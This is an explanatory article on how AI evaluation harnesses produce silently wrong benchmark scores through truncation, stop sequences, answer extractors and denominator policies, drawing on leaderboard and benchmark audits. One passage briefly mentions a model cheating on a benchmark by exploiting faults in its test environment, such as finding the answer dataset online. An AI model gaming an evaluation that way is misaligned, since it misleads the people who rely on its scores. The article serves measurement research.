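# Silent failures in AI evaluation harnesses and how measurement science could catch them

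## How an AI evaluation produces a score, and how it can fail silently

Developers, researchers and governments judge AI models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An evaluation harness is the software that runs a benchmark. It puts the questions to a model, collects the replies, grades them and adds up the score. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness and Stanford's HELM are two well-known examples. Like any software, a harness can have bugs. Some bugs stop the run with an error message, but others let it finish and produce a wrong score that looks like a correct one.

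### From one question to a score

GPQA-Diamond, for example, is a benchmark of 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. Each entry in the dataset holds a question, four options and the letter of the right one. The harness first wraps the question in a template with instructions on how to reply. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found a different template for this benchmark in each of four public code libraries. One of OpenAI's requires a last line that gives the answer letter in a fixed format, while EleutherAI's ends by prompting the model to think step by step.

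The harness then sends the model the prompt and some settings: the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), a maximum reply length, and sometimes a stop sequence, a string of characters at which generation ends. If the model is to act as an agent, a scaffold of prompts, tools and a control loop replaces this single call. The model returns text, often several paragraphs. An extractor, typically a search pattern, looks for the chosen letter, and a grader compares that letter with the answer key. For programming tasks, the grader runs tests on the code, and for open-ended questions, the grader is often a second language model. Finally, the harness averages the results over all 198 questions.

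Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, write this path as a nested function:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

S is the score, m is the model, and the other letters are stages. The stages run from the inside of the formula outwards, and the audit tracks nine settings across them.

| Letter | Stage | What it does | Settings |
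| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | Dataset | Supplies questions and answer key | (none of the nine) |
| P | Prompt | Turns each question into the text the model receives | Prompt template, chat formatting |
| I | Inference | Runs the model on that text | Decoding (temperature and the like), maximum length, stop sequences |
| E | Extraction and scoring | Finds the answer in the reply and marks it | Extraction rule, scoring rule, denominator policy |
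| A | Aggregation | Combines the marks into a score | Aggregation rule |

The denominator policy decides whether a reply that the harness cannot read still counts as a question attempted. Because the stages are nested, this policy also determines how every fault further in affects the score. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 questions right, but a length limit cuts off 25 of its replies before the final letter. Long replies tend to go with hard questions, so suppose only 10 of those 25 would have been right. The extractor finds no answer in any of the 25. A harness that counts unreadable replies as wrong reports 70%, while one that drops them reports 70 out of 75, or 93%. The same fault lowers the score under the first policy and raises it under the second, and neither run produces an error message.

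### What makes a failure silent

A silent failure is a fault in the harness that raises no error and yields a plausible but wrong score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an example. An automated loop was rewriting the instructions for an AI judge and keeping the version whose scores came closest to human ones. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's output lacked every field the harness expected. The harness caught the resulting exceptions and filled in a default score of 3 on every dimension. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken prompt, a mistake that only a human audit caught.

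The error handling caused that failure, though someone had presumably added it to make the harness more robust. In a second case from the same paper, an agent returned correct classifications as a list, but the scoring script expected a different structure and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding harness handled crashes, the bug either stopped the whole run, which is easy to notice, or produced a pass rate of 0%, which could go unnoticed as an error.

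A harness's own error count is weak evidence of how often it fails, because it includes only the failures that software recognises as errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) sorts 5,823 failed attempts by 18 models into wrong answers (95%), refusals (3%), replies that hit the length limit (2%) and harness errors (0.1%). The harness errors include malformed responses and exceeded usage quotas, which software can detect. A right answer that the grader misread would be counted as wrong, so the 0.1% doesn't show how often that happened. There is no sign that it happened often. An AI labeller attributed about three-quarters of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, and people spot-checked its labels.

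Several other problems also produce misleading scores. They can be distinguished from harness failures by asking whether a corrected harness would give a different score for the same model and questions. If the test questions leaked into the training data, the score would stay the same, because the model did give those answers and the harness counted them correctly. The score would also stay the same if the benchmark measured the wrong thing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The accuracy figure may have been correct, but it did not measure diversity.

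Cheating by a model is harder to distinguish from a silent failure, because it often relies on a fault in the test environment, and fixing that fault changes the score. For example, Epoch AI notes that an agent with web access may find the original dataset or a site that hosts parts of it. But this kind of fault produces a wrong score only if the model exploits it, whereas a silent failure does not require the model to exploit anything. Writers on the subject do not always make these distinctions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists both unrepresentative task sets and caches shared between trials as "silent" causes of misleading agent scores, though an engineer can fix the cache, while unrepresentative tasks call for a new benchmark.

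### Bias, repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for the errors of an instrument that runs smoothly but reads wrong. Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, a page from a statistics textbook, explains bias with a bathroom scale that always reads 3 pounds too high. Someone who weighs 150 pounds sees 153 every time they step on it, and the extra 3 pounds are the scale's bias. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when the measurement is repeated, and bias as an estimate of that error. The cause of a systematic error may be unknown.

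Repeatability is how closely successive results agree when nothing changes. NIST (1994), the American standards institute, defines the conditions as the same procedure, observer, instrument and place, with a short time between readings. The new scale has perfect repeatability. Once it rusts, it might read 152, 155, 151 and 154 for the same person, which is worse repeatability with the same bias, since the readings still average 153. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when conditions do change, and NIST requires anyone reporting it to specify which conditions changed. The owner does a small test of reproducibility by stepping onto a second scale at the doctor's and seeing 150. The difference shows that something is off, but doesn't by itself show which scale is wrong.

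Each reading is then a sum:

reading = true value + bias + random error

Averaging n independent readings shrinks the typical random error of the average by a factor of √n but does not reduce the bias. A thousand readings from the bathroom scale would give a very precise estimate of 153. Similarly, if a harness's stop sequence cuts off the same answers on every run, the runs will agree and the error bars will be narrow, but the score will still be wrong.

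The bias of a harness usually depends on the model, so it can reorder a leaderboard, whereas the bathroom scale adds 3 pounds to everyone and still ranks a family correctly by weight. A length limit lowers the score of a model that reasons at length more than that of a terse one, and a strict extractor penalises models whose answers differ from the format it accepts.

The idea of treating AI benchmarks as measuring instruments goes back to *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019). The paper argues that scientists in other fields never report a mass or a length without the precision of the device, yet AI researchers routinely compare two systems on a dataset without checking whether the dataset can resolve the difference. Its example is WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. The standard deviation of a pair's ratings was 1.7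 points on average. When the researchers collected new ratings under the original guidelines, the average ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.87, but the average standard deviation rose to 2.06.

They then took four systems whose published correlations with the average human ratings ranged from 0.739 to 0.841, and recomputed each system's correlation with every rater separately. No pair of systems differed significantly (p-values ran from 0.19 to 0.72), and Welty and colleagues concluded that the instrument could not distinguish the four. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the published figures fit a test that treats the four sets of correlations as independent. All four sets come from the same raters, so a paired test would be more sensitive. The case also concerns only the human ratings inside a benchmark, not the software around it. Still, the proposal is useful for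 a harness, because evaluators can ask how much of a difference between two scores comes from the instrument.

### How far the instrument moves the ranking

In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on eight public benchmarks, which together contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. Two of the models were proprietary, four were general models with downloadable weights, and four were specialised for cybersecurity by their developers. The researchers reconstructed each benchmark's pipeline from its documentation and again from its released code, and recorded where the two disagreed. They examined nine settings per benchmark, 72 in total, and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone. Where possible, they then changed one setting at a time and measured the effect. For the later stages they could re-grade stored replies, which isolates the change exactly,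 but a change to the prompt or to inference requires new replies.

They define a "failure mode" as a recurring feature of the evaluation procedure that can change scores without any change in the model's capability. They found 15: two in the datasets, three in prompts, three in inference, four in extraction and scoring, and three in aggregation. Every benchmark had at least two. A single choice can change a score by more than 80 percentage points, as happened when a stop sequence ended the output before the model had begun its answer. Not all 15 are silent failures of a harness. For example, most of the benchmarks test almost nothing but recall or almost nothing but analysis, which is a problem with what they measure.

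To see how this affects model comparisons, the researchers built their own harness, which handles the nine settings the same way wherever a benchmark's meaning allows, without changing the questions or answer keys. Nine of the ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark, while GPT-5.4 never moved more than one. Google's Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight benchmarks. On the computer security part of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, all four specialised models fell three to seven places, and the correlation between old and new rankings was −0.47, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The highest correlation on any benchmark was 0.73.

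Chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the larger shifts in rank, even though that part of MMLU has only 100 questions. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three ranks or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They did not measure how much scores vary when a model answers the same questions again. The new ranking is not definitive either. The standardized harness uses a language model to extract and judge answers, and although a second judge agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts, the two could share a bias. Some choices, such as whether to give partial credit, have no single right answer. The audit is therefore much better evidence that these rankings depend on the pipeline than that any particular model's new rank is correct. It also covers a single field, and Berriche and colleagues did not test how far the results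 carry over to others.

### Why bug reports miss silent failures

In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a broader but shallower view, studying 57 open-source harnesses through GitHub issues filed by users and developers. They labelled a sample of 377 issues by hand, calibrated a language model against it, and then classified 16,560 issues by cause. The most common cause was missing features (24.3%), followed by poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs, outputs or internal state (17.2%). Scoring errors, where the code runs but computes the wrong result, made up 8.3%, or roughly 1,400 issues.

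Zhao and colleagues give several reasons why scoring errors are hard to see. The harness throws no exception and its output looks plausible. Unlike an ordinary software test, which passes or fails, a benchmark score is a continuous average, so a fault may shift it only slightly. And there is usually no independent reference for what the score should have been, so the harness's own output is treated as correct. One of their examples is a function in Hugging Face's Evaluate library for scoring image segmentation. It should have divided the correctly marked area by everything that either the model or the answer key had marked, but it divided by the answer key's area alone, which gives a more lenient measure called recall. The results looked reasonable until a user checked them against another implementation.

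The 8.3% is a share of complaints, many of them feature requests, so it does not show what share of harness faults are silent or that silent faults are rare. A scoring error is counted only after someone notices it, so the errors that are hardest to notice are the least likely to be counted. Users who never get a harness installed do not reach the scoring stage. Zhao and colleagues add that their counts reflect how often people report a problem, not how much damage it does. A typo in the documentation and a bug that corrupts a leaderboard each count as one issue.

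Few harnesses have features that help users notice silent failures. Only 22.8% of the 57 can quantify the uncertainty of a score, and only five (8.8%) can alert the user when a score has dropped between runs. Zhao and colleagues argue that without such features, a whole class of defects never reaches the issue tracker.

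## Answers cut off before they are finished

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Generation ends when the model produces an end marker, when its text matches a stop sequence, or when it reaches the harness's token limit. Only the end marker means that the model has finished. The other two can truncate the answer, leaving it incomplete. The server usually returns a code that shows when a reply has hit the limit, but a grader that reads only the text will treat the reply like any other wrong answer.

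A token limit caps the cost of a reply that would otherwise never end. Stop sequences help with models that only continue text, because these models often answer the question and then write another question.

Models that reason at length before answering are the most exposed, because the reasoning and the answer usually share one limit. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, write this as

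|Z| + |A| ≤ b

where Z is the reasoning, A is the answer and b is the limit in tokens. The answer comes last, so it is the part that goes missing when the reasoning runs long. A longer reply also gives a stop sequence more chances to turn up by accident.

### Four cases

The oldest case comes from Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models. In 2023 its maintainers added DROP, a benchmark in which models read a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate with the facts in it. Its F1 score measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how much the words in a reply overlap with those in the answer key. Most models scored below 10, including many that did well on the leaderboard's other benchmarks.

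The maintainers first found a fault in how the harness normalized numbers. Before comparing a reply with the answer key, the harness converted numbers to a standard form, so that a 10 in the key became 10.0. It split the reply into words at spaces but not at line breaks. If a model wrote 10, then a blank line and the word "Passage", the harness treated all of this as one word. Because that word was not a number, the harness did not convert the 10 in it, and the reply did not match 10.0.

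This did not explain all of the low scores. The team behind Zeno, a tool for exploring evaluation results, looked at five of the models and noticed that none had got any decimal answers right. The harness used a full stop as its stop sequence, so an answer of 12.25 was cut off at 12. The same setting made other replies too long. Some models copied the layout of the examples in the prompt, writing the answer, a blank line and then a new passage, and continued until the first full stop in that passage. The extra words lowered their F1 scores.

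Hugging Face tried cutting the stored replies at the first line break. The new DROP scores agreed well with the models' other scores, but the cut could not restore missing digits. In 10% of cases the right answer was a decimal and the reply contained its correct beginning. Of the remaining replies, 40% ended in a number that might be incomplete. A proper repair meant rerunning more than half of the examples, and the leaderboard's last full update had taken eight years of GPU time. The harness had also followed the benchmark's official code closely, so someone would first have had to write a new version, and Hugging Face removed the benchmark from the leaderboard instead.

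In 2024 the same leaderboard had a similar problem with GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. Its year-old copy of EleutherAI's harness ended a model's answer at any colon. Llama 3 sometimes wrote a colon in the middle of its working, and one reply was cut off after a single clause. In *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, a post on the leaderboard's forum, ArkaAbacus reported that removing the colon from the list of stop sequences raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score from 85.8% to 90.9%. The score of Smaug, a model built on Llama 3, rose from 67.8% to 88.9%.

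The maintainers knew about the problem and were preparing an upgrade. They replied that the overall ranking should be fair because they had frozen the harness to give every model the same set-up. The figures in the post are evidence against this, at least for GSM8K. The colon lowered one model's score by 5 points and a close relative's by 21, widening the gap between them from 2 points to 18.

The released code for RedSage-Bench, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, stops generation at the first line break. This suits a model that replies with one letter, but Qwen3.6 opens with a block of reasoning that contains the first line break. The extractor therefore received empty text, and the model scored 0.0% on all five tasks. The researchers then removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to end, and deleted the reasoning before extraction.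 With these changes, Qwen3.6 averaged 85.9%, and its task scores ranged from 81.4% to 90.1%. The other nine models did not have this problem.

SecEval, another benchmark in the audit, limits replies to five tokens because a reply should contain only the letters of the correct options. The Azure service through which the researchers ran GPT-5.4 does not accept a limit below 16. It rejected all 2,189 requests, so GPT-5.4 never received a question. The harness stored each error message as the model's reply, and the extractor searched the message for letters from A to D. A few of the extracted answers matched the answer key by chance, giving GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. This is not strictly truncation, since there was no reply to cut short, but the cause was again a limit that did not suit the model.

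Comparing the SecEval scores with chance would have exposed the fault. About 58% of the questions have one correct option, so a program that picked one of four letters at random would score roughly 14%. The same comparison would not have revealed a problem with Llama 3's 85.8% on GSM8K.

### How truncation biases a score

Small losses are harder to notice and can still change a ranking. Suppose that a model would get a share p of the questions right if it could always finish, and that the harness truncates a share t of its replies and counts them as wrong. Suppose also that truncation is independent of correctness, meaning that it hits right and wrong answers equally often. Then

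observed score = p(1 − t)

and the bias is −pt. Take model A with p = 80% and t = 10%, and model B with p = 76% and t = 1%. A's score falls to 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%, and B's to 0.76 × 0.99 = 75.2%, so the weaker model leads by about 3 points. With B's rate fixed at 1%, A falls behind as soon as the harness truncates more than about 6% of its replies.

Dividing A's 72% by 0.9 gives back 80%, as does leaving the truncated replies out of the calculation, but both corrections assume that truncation is independent of whether the answer would have been right. Hard questions tend to need longer answers, so a model would often have got the truncated ones wrong anyway. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), the accuracy of two small reasoning models fell by about 9 points for every additional 512 tokens in a reply. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026)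 shows the same pattern between benchmarks. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, all eight models in that study had truncation rates below 1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On AIME, a harder competition, the rates were 7% to 11% for the four reasoning models and 0.3% to 7% for the other four.

If A in the example would have answered only 40% of its truncated questions correctly, its score without a limit would be 72% + 0.10 × 40% = 76%. That is about level with B, and the "corrected" 80% would be 4 points too high.

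Nie and colleagues use a formula that does not assume independence:

accuracy at limit b = F(b) × α_c + (1 − F(b)) × α_t

With a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode finished only 37.4% of its replies on GSM8K, and 99.0% of those were right. For the rest, the extractor looked for an answer in the unfinished text and fell back on the last number, which gave 31.8% accuracy. Overall accuracy was 56.9%. With 2,048 tokens, the reasoning mode caught up with the model's direct mode, which scores about 93%. The 512-token score was therefore about 36 points too low, while leaving out the truncated replies would have made it about 6 points too high.

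Truncation rates vary with the prompt and do not always rise with difficulty, so no single correction factor will work for every benchmark. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) had GPT-5 add binary numbers of different sizes, and 3% to 25% of the replies hit the length limit, depending on how the prompt presented the numbers. This happened most often at medium sizes. Leaving out the truncated replies would have raised accuracy at those sizes by up to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

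To compare models, evaluators can score only the questions that every model finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, did this with four models at limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On MATH-500 at the highest limit, GPT-OSS 20B came first with 71.0% when truncated replies counted as wrong. On the questions that all four models finished, Qwen-3 32B came first with 86.7%. This method treats the models equally, but it favours easy questions and may leave few questions to compare. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen-3 32B hit the limit on 59.7% of the questions and LLaMA-3.3 70B on 0.5%, and only 71 of the 198 questions remained.

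Evaluators can also compute the score twice, counting every truncated reply first as wrong and then as right. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) applies this method to AI judges, which can also run out of tokens. There, a solution needs approval from a majority of judgments, and a judgment that ends without a verdict cannot count as approval, so a solution can fail even if no judge rejected it. Recomputing the score with all unfinished judgments counted as approvals gives an upper limit on how much they could have lowered it.

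### How often it happens

*ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of about 800 difficult science problems from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports truncation rates for six models at a limit of 32,768 tokens. The rate was zero for o4-mini, 1.58% for o3, 2.16% for DeepSeek-R1, 3.49% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.22% for Doubao-Seed-1.6 and 10.38% for Grok-4. The laboratory also reran some models with double the limit, which allows a rough test of the p(1 − t) formula. The fourth column below shows the first score divided by 1 − t.

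| Model | Truncated at 32k | Score at 32k | Score predicted without truncation | Score at 64k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1.58% | 33.8% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Grok-4 | 10.38% | 34.1% | 38.0% | not reported |

The prediction fits Gemini exactly, though this may be luck. For o3 the gain is larger than truncation can explain, since recovering every truncated answer would add only 1.6 points. The rest could be chance, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.6, or the rates and scores may come from different runs. Grok-4 would move ahead of both other models if independence held for it. It probably gains less, for the reasons above, but the limit could well have decided the order of these three.

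Easy questions produce fewer truncations. *Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026, consists of tasks that people typically solve in about a minute. Only 2% of its failed attempts hit the length limit, or about 0.2% of all 58,752 attempts. More than half of these came from Claude Haiku 5.5, which hit the limit on 2.0% of its attempts. The main score requires 16 correct attempts in a row across four versions of a task, so the model's few truncations affected 14.7% of its task groups. If its truncations and a handful of refusals counted as correct, its score would rise from 41.6% to 45.6% and pass that of Gemini 3.6 Flash.

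### How large the effect can be

LayerLens' *The Setup Shapes the Score*, a company blog post, reports that changing only the token limit moved a model's accuracy by 70 percentage points, but it does not name the study. The figure may come from Nie and colleagues, who report a gap of 69.5 points for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, but that gap is between the model's reasoning mode (18.0%) and its direct mode (87.5%) at the same limit of 256 tokens. The same paper also reports a 69.1-point difference from changing the limit alone. In reasoning mode, the larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% on GSM8K with 512 tokens and 87.5% with 4,096.

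Such swings occur only when the limit is far below what the model normally uses, and they stop once nearly every reply fits. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made none wrong. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one wrong. The replies grew by only 2.9 tokens on average, so the higher limit required almost no extra computation.

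Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that a higher limit could turn right answers into wrong ones, on up to 19% of questions for one model, even among finished replies. They attribute this to overthinking, but a more likely cause is poor repeatability, where a server returns different outputs for the same prompt. The models could not see the limit, which was a server setting, and the temperature was 0, so a reply that finishes within 1,024 tokens should come out the same under a limit of 4,096.

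### When a limit is part of the test

Some applications need an answer within a set time, so an unfinished answer is a real failure in those cases. For this reason, *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* tests 30 models under token limits and relates those limits to response times on actual devices. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider it legitimate to measure either the ability to answer given enough tokens or the ability to answer within a budget, but it is an error to report the second as if it were the first.

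A deliberate limit needs a reason that others can check. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), a study of whether separate copies of a model can coordinate, allows 2,500 tokens for one copy's message and the reasoning before it. In trial runs without a limit, successful attempts almost always ended well before 2,500 tokens, while longer attempts were stuck in loops. The study did not try 2,000 or 3,000 tokens, so the effect of the exact value is unknown. Cutting answers off at a colon on GSM8K or at a line break on RedSage-Bench has no comparable justification, because no user would want a model to stop there.

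Even a justified token limit can understate what a model could do within it, because the model may not be adjusting its output to fit. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut a small Qwen model off at 2,048 tokens instead of about 8,000, and its average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions trained to reason more briefly also used about 2,000 tokens but scored 61.0% and 62.3%. Asking for a shorter reply in the prompt may not be enough; *Inference for Reasoning Models* warns that models do not reliably keep to a requested budget.

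A single token limit may be the wrong design for measuring what a model is capable of. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. On some benchmarks, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, scores kept rising well past the usual budget. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed limit can hide progress from one generation to the next. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, so extra tokens were not the only help they had. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score as a curve over the amount of computation used, which shows what different users could get from the model, from those with few resources to those who are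 well funded.

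## Answers the harness cannot read or reads wrongly

A complete, correct reply can score zero because the extractor does not find the answer in it. The harness can at least count such replies as invalid. If the extractor instead picks out the wrong letter or number, the harness grades something the model did not give as its answer, and the count of invalid responses does not include the error.

### How an extractor finds an answer

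Models do not always follow the format specified in the prompt, so many extractors try several regular expressions (search patterns) in turn, from strict to loose. One extractor, which Berriche and colleagues used for comparison in their cybersecurity audit, first looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter from A to D. If that fails, it looks for a line with only a single letter, then for a line that starts with one of the four letters, and finally for one of those letters alone anywhere in the reply.

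Loose patterns find more answers, but they also match more text that is not an answer. In the code as the audit prints it, the third step would read a line that begins with "Because" as B. The evaluation code for MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options, ends by searching for the last standalone capital letter from A to J, so it can mistake the pronoun "I" for an answer. How often a harness falls back on its looser patterns depends on the model. *ABCD* (2026), which used similar patterns, found that the strictest one was enough for over 95% of replies from most models, but for only 70% to 80% of replies from two DeepSeek models.

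Mathematical answers need a further step, because 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer written differently. A symbolic grader converts the reply and the answer key into algebraic expressions, often with the Python library SymPy, and checks whether they are equal. The conversion can go wrong too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes an extractor for MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, that treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. A German answer of 1.000, meaning one thousand, would become 1.

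### One output, several scores

*Inference for Reasoning Models* ran three extractors on the same stored replies from Qwen3-8B to the GSM8K problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Requiring a number after four hash marks, the marker in GSM8K's own solutions, gave 87.87%, because some right answers lacked the marker. A looser rule, which looked for answer phrases and equals signs, gave only 54.59%, because it often picked up an intermediate result.

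Sometimes an extractor does not follow the answer format its own prompt requires. One task in CTI-Bench, a benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, asks for a CVSS vector, a coded description of a software vulnerability's severity. The prompt requires the vector on the last line, but the released extractor takes the last vector anywhere in the reply. AthenaBench, which has a similar task, reads only the last line. In one reply, Primus-Merged, a model specialised for cybersecurity, gave the correct vector and then added unrelated text about a course unit. CTI-Bench's rule marks this reply as correct, while AthenaBench's finds no answer in it. Across all ten models, the two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the replies in which at least one of them found a vector. The rate was 96.5% for Primus-Merged and zero for GPT-5.4.

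RedSage-Bench computes three scores from the same replies without making any of them the official score. Exact match requires the reply to be only the answer, prefix match requires it to begin with the answer, and the third rule uses a regular expression to search it for a letter.

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Regular expression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
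| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged had a gap of 79.7 points because it usually gave the right letter first and then explained it. Even the most lenient score is not always fair. GPT-OSS's was 25.5%, about what random guessing would earn on four-option questions, so the pattern was probably picking up stray letters. When the researchers generated new replies with their standardized harness and had a language model read them, GPT-OSS scored about 85%.

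### What the old maths grader missed

The largest documented correction of this kind is on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which had already had trouble with stop sequences. Its maths test, MATH-Hard, has 1,324 problems. Models saw five worked examples and had to end their own answers with the same words: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at three steps:

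- **Extraction.** If a model introduced its answer in other words or put it in a box, as mathematicians often do, the harness found nothing.
- **Conversion.** SymPy could not read many intervals, matrices and percentages. It read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as just 0.
- **Comparison.** The harness treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and also "k = 1" and "1".

Hugging Face replaced the grader with Math-Verify, a tool that handles these cases, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. On average, models were credited with 61 more solved problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where answers are often sets or matrices, and a few models gained almost 90 points on these subsets. DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled their scores, and Qwen models more than doubled theirs. The top 20 in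 maths changed substantially, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead, followed by Qwen derivatives. On the overall leaderboard, the top four stayed the same, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

Hugging Face does not report how often Math-Verify accepts a wrong answer, so some of the gain could come from wrong answers marked correct. Most of it is probably real, at least for Qwen. Hugging Face began investigating because the Qwen models scored far below their developers' published figures, and the listed examples are plainly equivalent answers.

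A harness can read a reply and still mark a correct answer wrong when comparing it with the reference answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured reading failures and comparison failures separately for 36 models on 15 tasks. They asked the models to end with "Final answer:" and compared the regular-expression scores with the verdicts of a large language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.

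| Model and task | Total loss | From unreadable replies | From wrong comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 70B, maths | 30.4 points | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 points | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, questions about a passage | 28.7 points | 0.0 | 28.7 |

Gemma followed the format, but its answers were wordier than the answer key and failed the text comparison. A harness that tracked only unreadable replies would have flagged Llama and missed the other two.

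### A second model as the extractor

A second language model can find the answer anywhere in a reply, but it may make mistakes. MedVision, a benchmark for measurements on medical images, limits these mistakes by giving the second model very little to decide. According to MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the second model sees neither the image nor the right answer, and it has to quote the sentence in the reply that contains the answer. A program then checks that the quote occurs in the reply and copies the number from there, so the second model cannot introduce a number of its own.

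The benchmark's strict pattern had rejected 23.0% of replies about tumour size, 26.2% of those about angles and distances, and 6.6% of those about object detection. For Llama-3.2-11B, the share of readable replies about tumours rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. These figures do not measure how many answers were right.

The judge in the cybersecurity audit has a harder task because it extracts and grades the answer in one step, with the correct answer in view. The researchers drew 120 replies from groups they expected to be difficult, and human annotators found that the judge was right on 113. In some of its seven errors, the judge gave credit for an answer the model had never committed to. That mistake should be less likely if the judge cannot see the correct answer.

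### Which replies belong in the denominator

If a harness asks n questions and can read v of the replies, of which c are correct, its score depends on its denominator policy. It reports c/v if it drops unreadable replies and c/n if it counts them as wrong.

Another CTI-Bench task asks models to match a vulnerability to a category of software weakness, and its released code leaves invalid responses out of the score. Google's Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of the 1,000 questions, and both were right. It scored 100.0%, 22 points ahead of the next model, but 0.2% when all 1,000 questions were counted.

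The 0.2% is also a poor measure of Gemma-4's ability. Most of its other replies contained no category code, and some just repeated a number, so no extractor could have recovered an answer from them. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% with the standardized harness, which changed how the model received the questions. Dropping invalid responses came closer to the standardized score for Primus-Nemotron on a SECURE benchmark question set about software weaknesses. The model scored 100.0% over its readable replies, 9.4% over all questions and 94.1% with the standardized harness.

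Without new replies, the harness can still give limits for the score. As with truncated replies, it counts every invalid response first as wrong and then as right:

lowest possible score = c/n

highest possible score = (c + n − v)/n

The distance between the limits is (n − v)/n, the share of invalid responses. Gemma-4's limits are 0.2% and 100.0%, so the run provides almost no information about the model's ability on this task.

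In a more ordinary case, suppose a harness asks a model 1,000 questions, can read 900 of the replies and marks 720 of those correct. The score is 720/900 = 80% over the readable replies and 720/1,000 = 72% over all questions, which counts the unreadable replies as wrong. If all 100 unreadable replies were right, the score over all questions would be 820/1,000 = 82%, so that score could be anywhere from 72% to 82%. The 80% is correct only if the model was right as often in its unreadable replies as in its readable ones.

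Suppose a second model gives 1,000 readable replies and gets 78% right. The first model scores higher than the second if the harness drops invalid responses and lower if it counts them as wrong. Since 78% lies between the first model's limits, we cannot tell from the data which model is better.

The limits assume that the harness graded every readable reply correctly. Gemma-3 27B had almost no invalid responses on questions about a passage, so its limits would have been very close together, and both would have been almost 29 points too low.

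### Replacing a missing answer with a default

Some harnesses substitute a value when they find no answer. *ABCD*, for example, picks an option at random. With ten options, this would add about 10 correct answers to the 720 in the example above and raise the score over all questions from 72% to 73%. The effect is small and predictable, but the final score no longer shows that any answers were missing.

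A default can distort results more when the harness measures error on a numerical scale. For example, the default score of 3 in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* let a broken prompt win.

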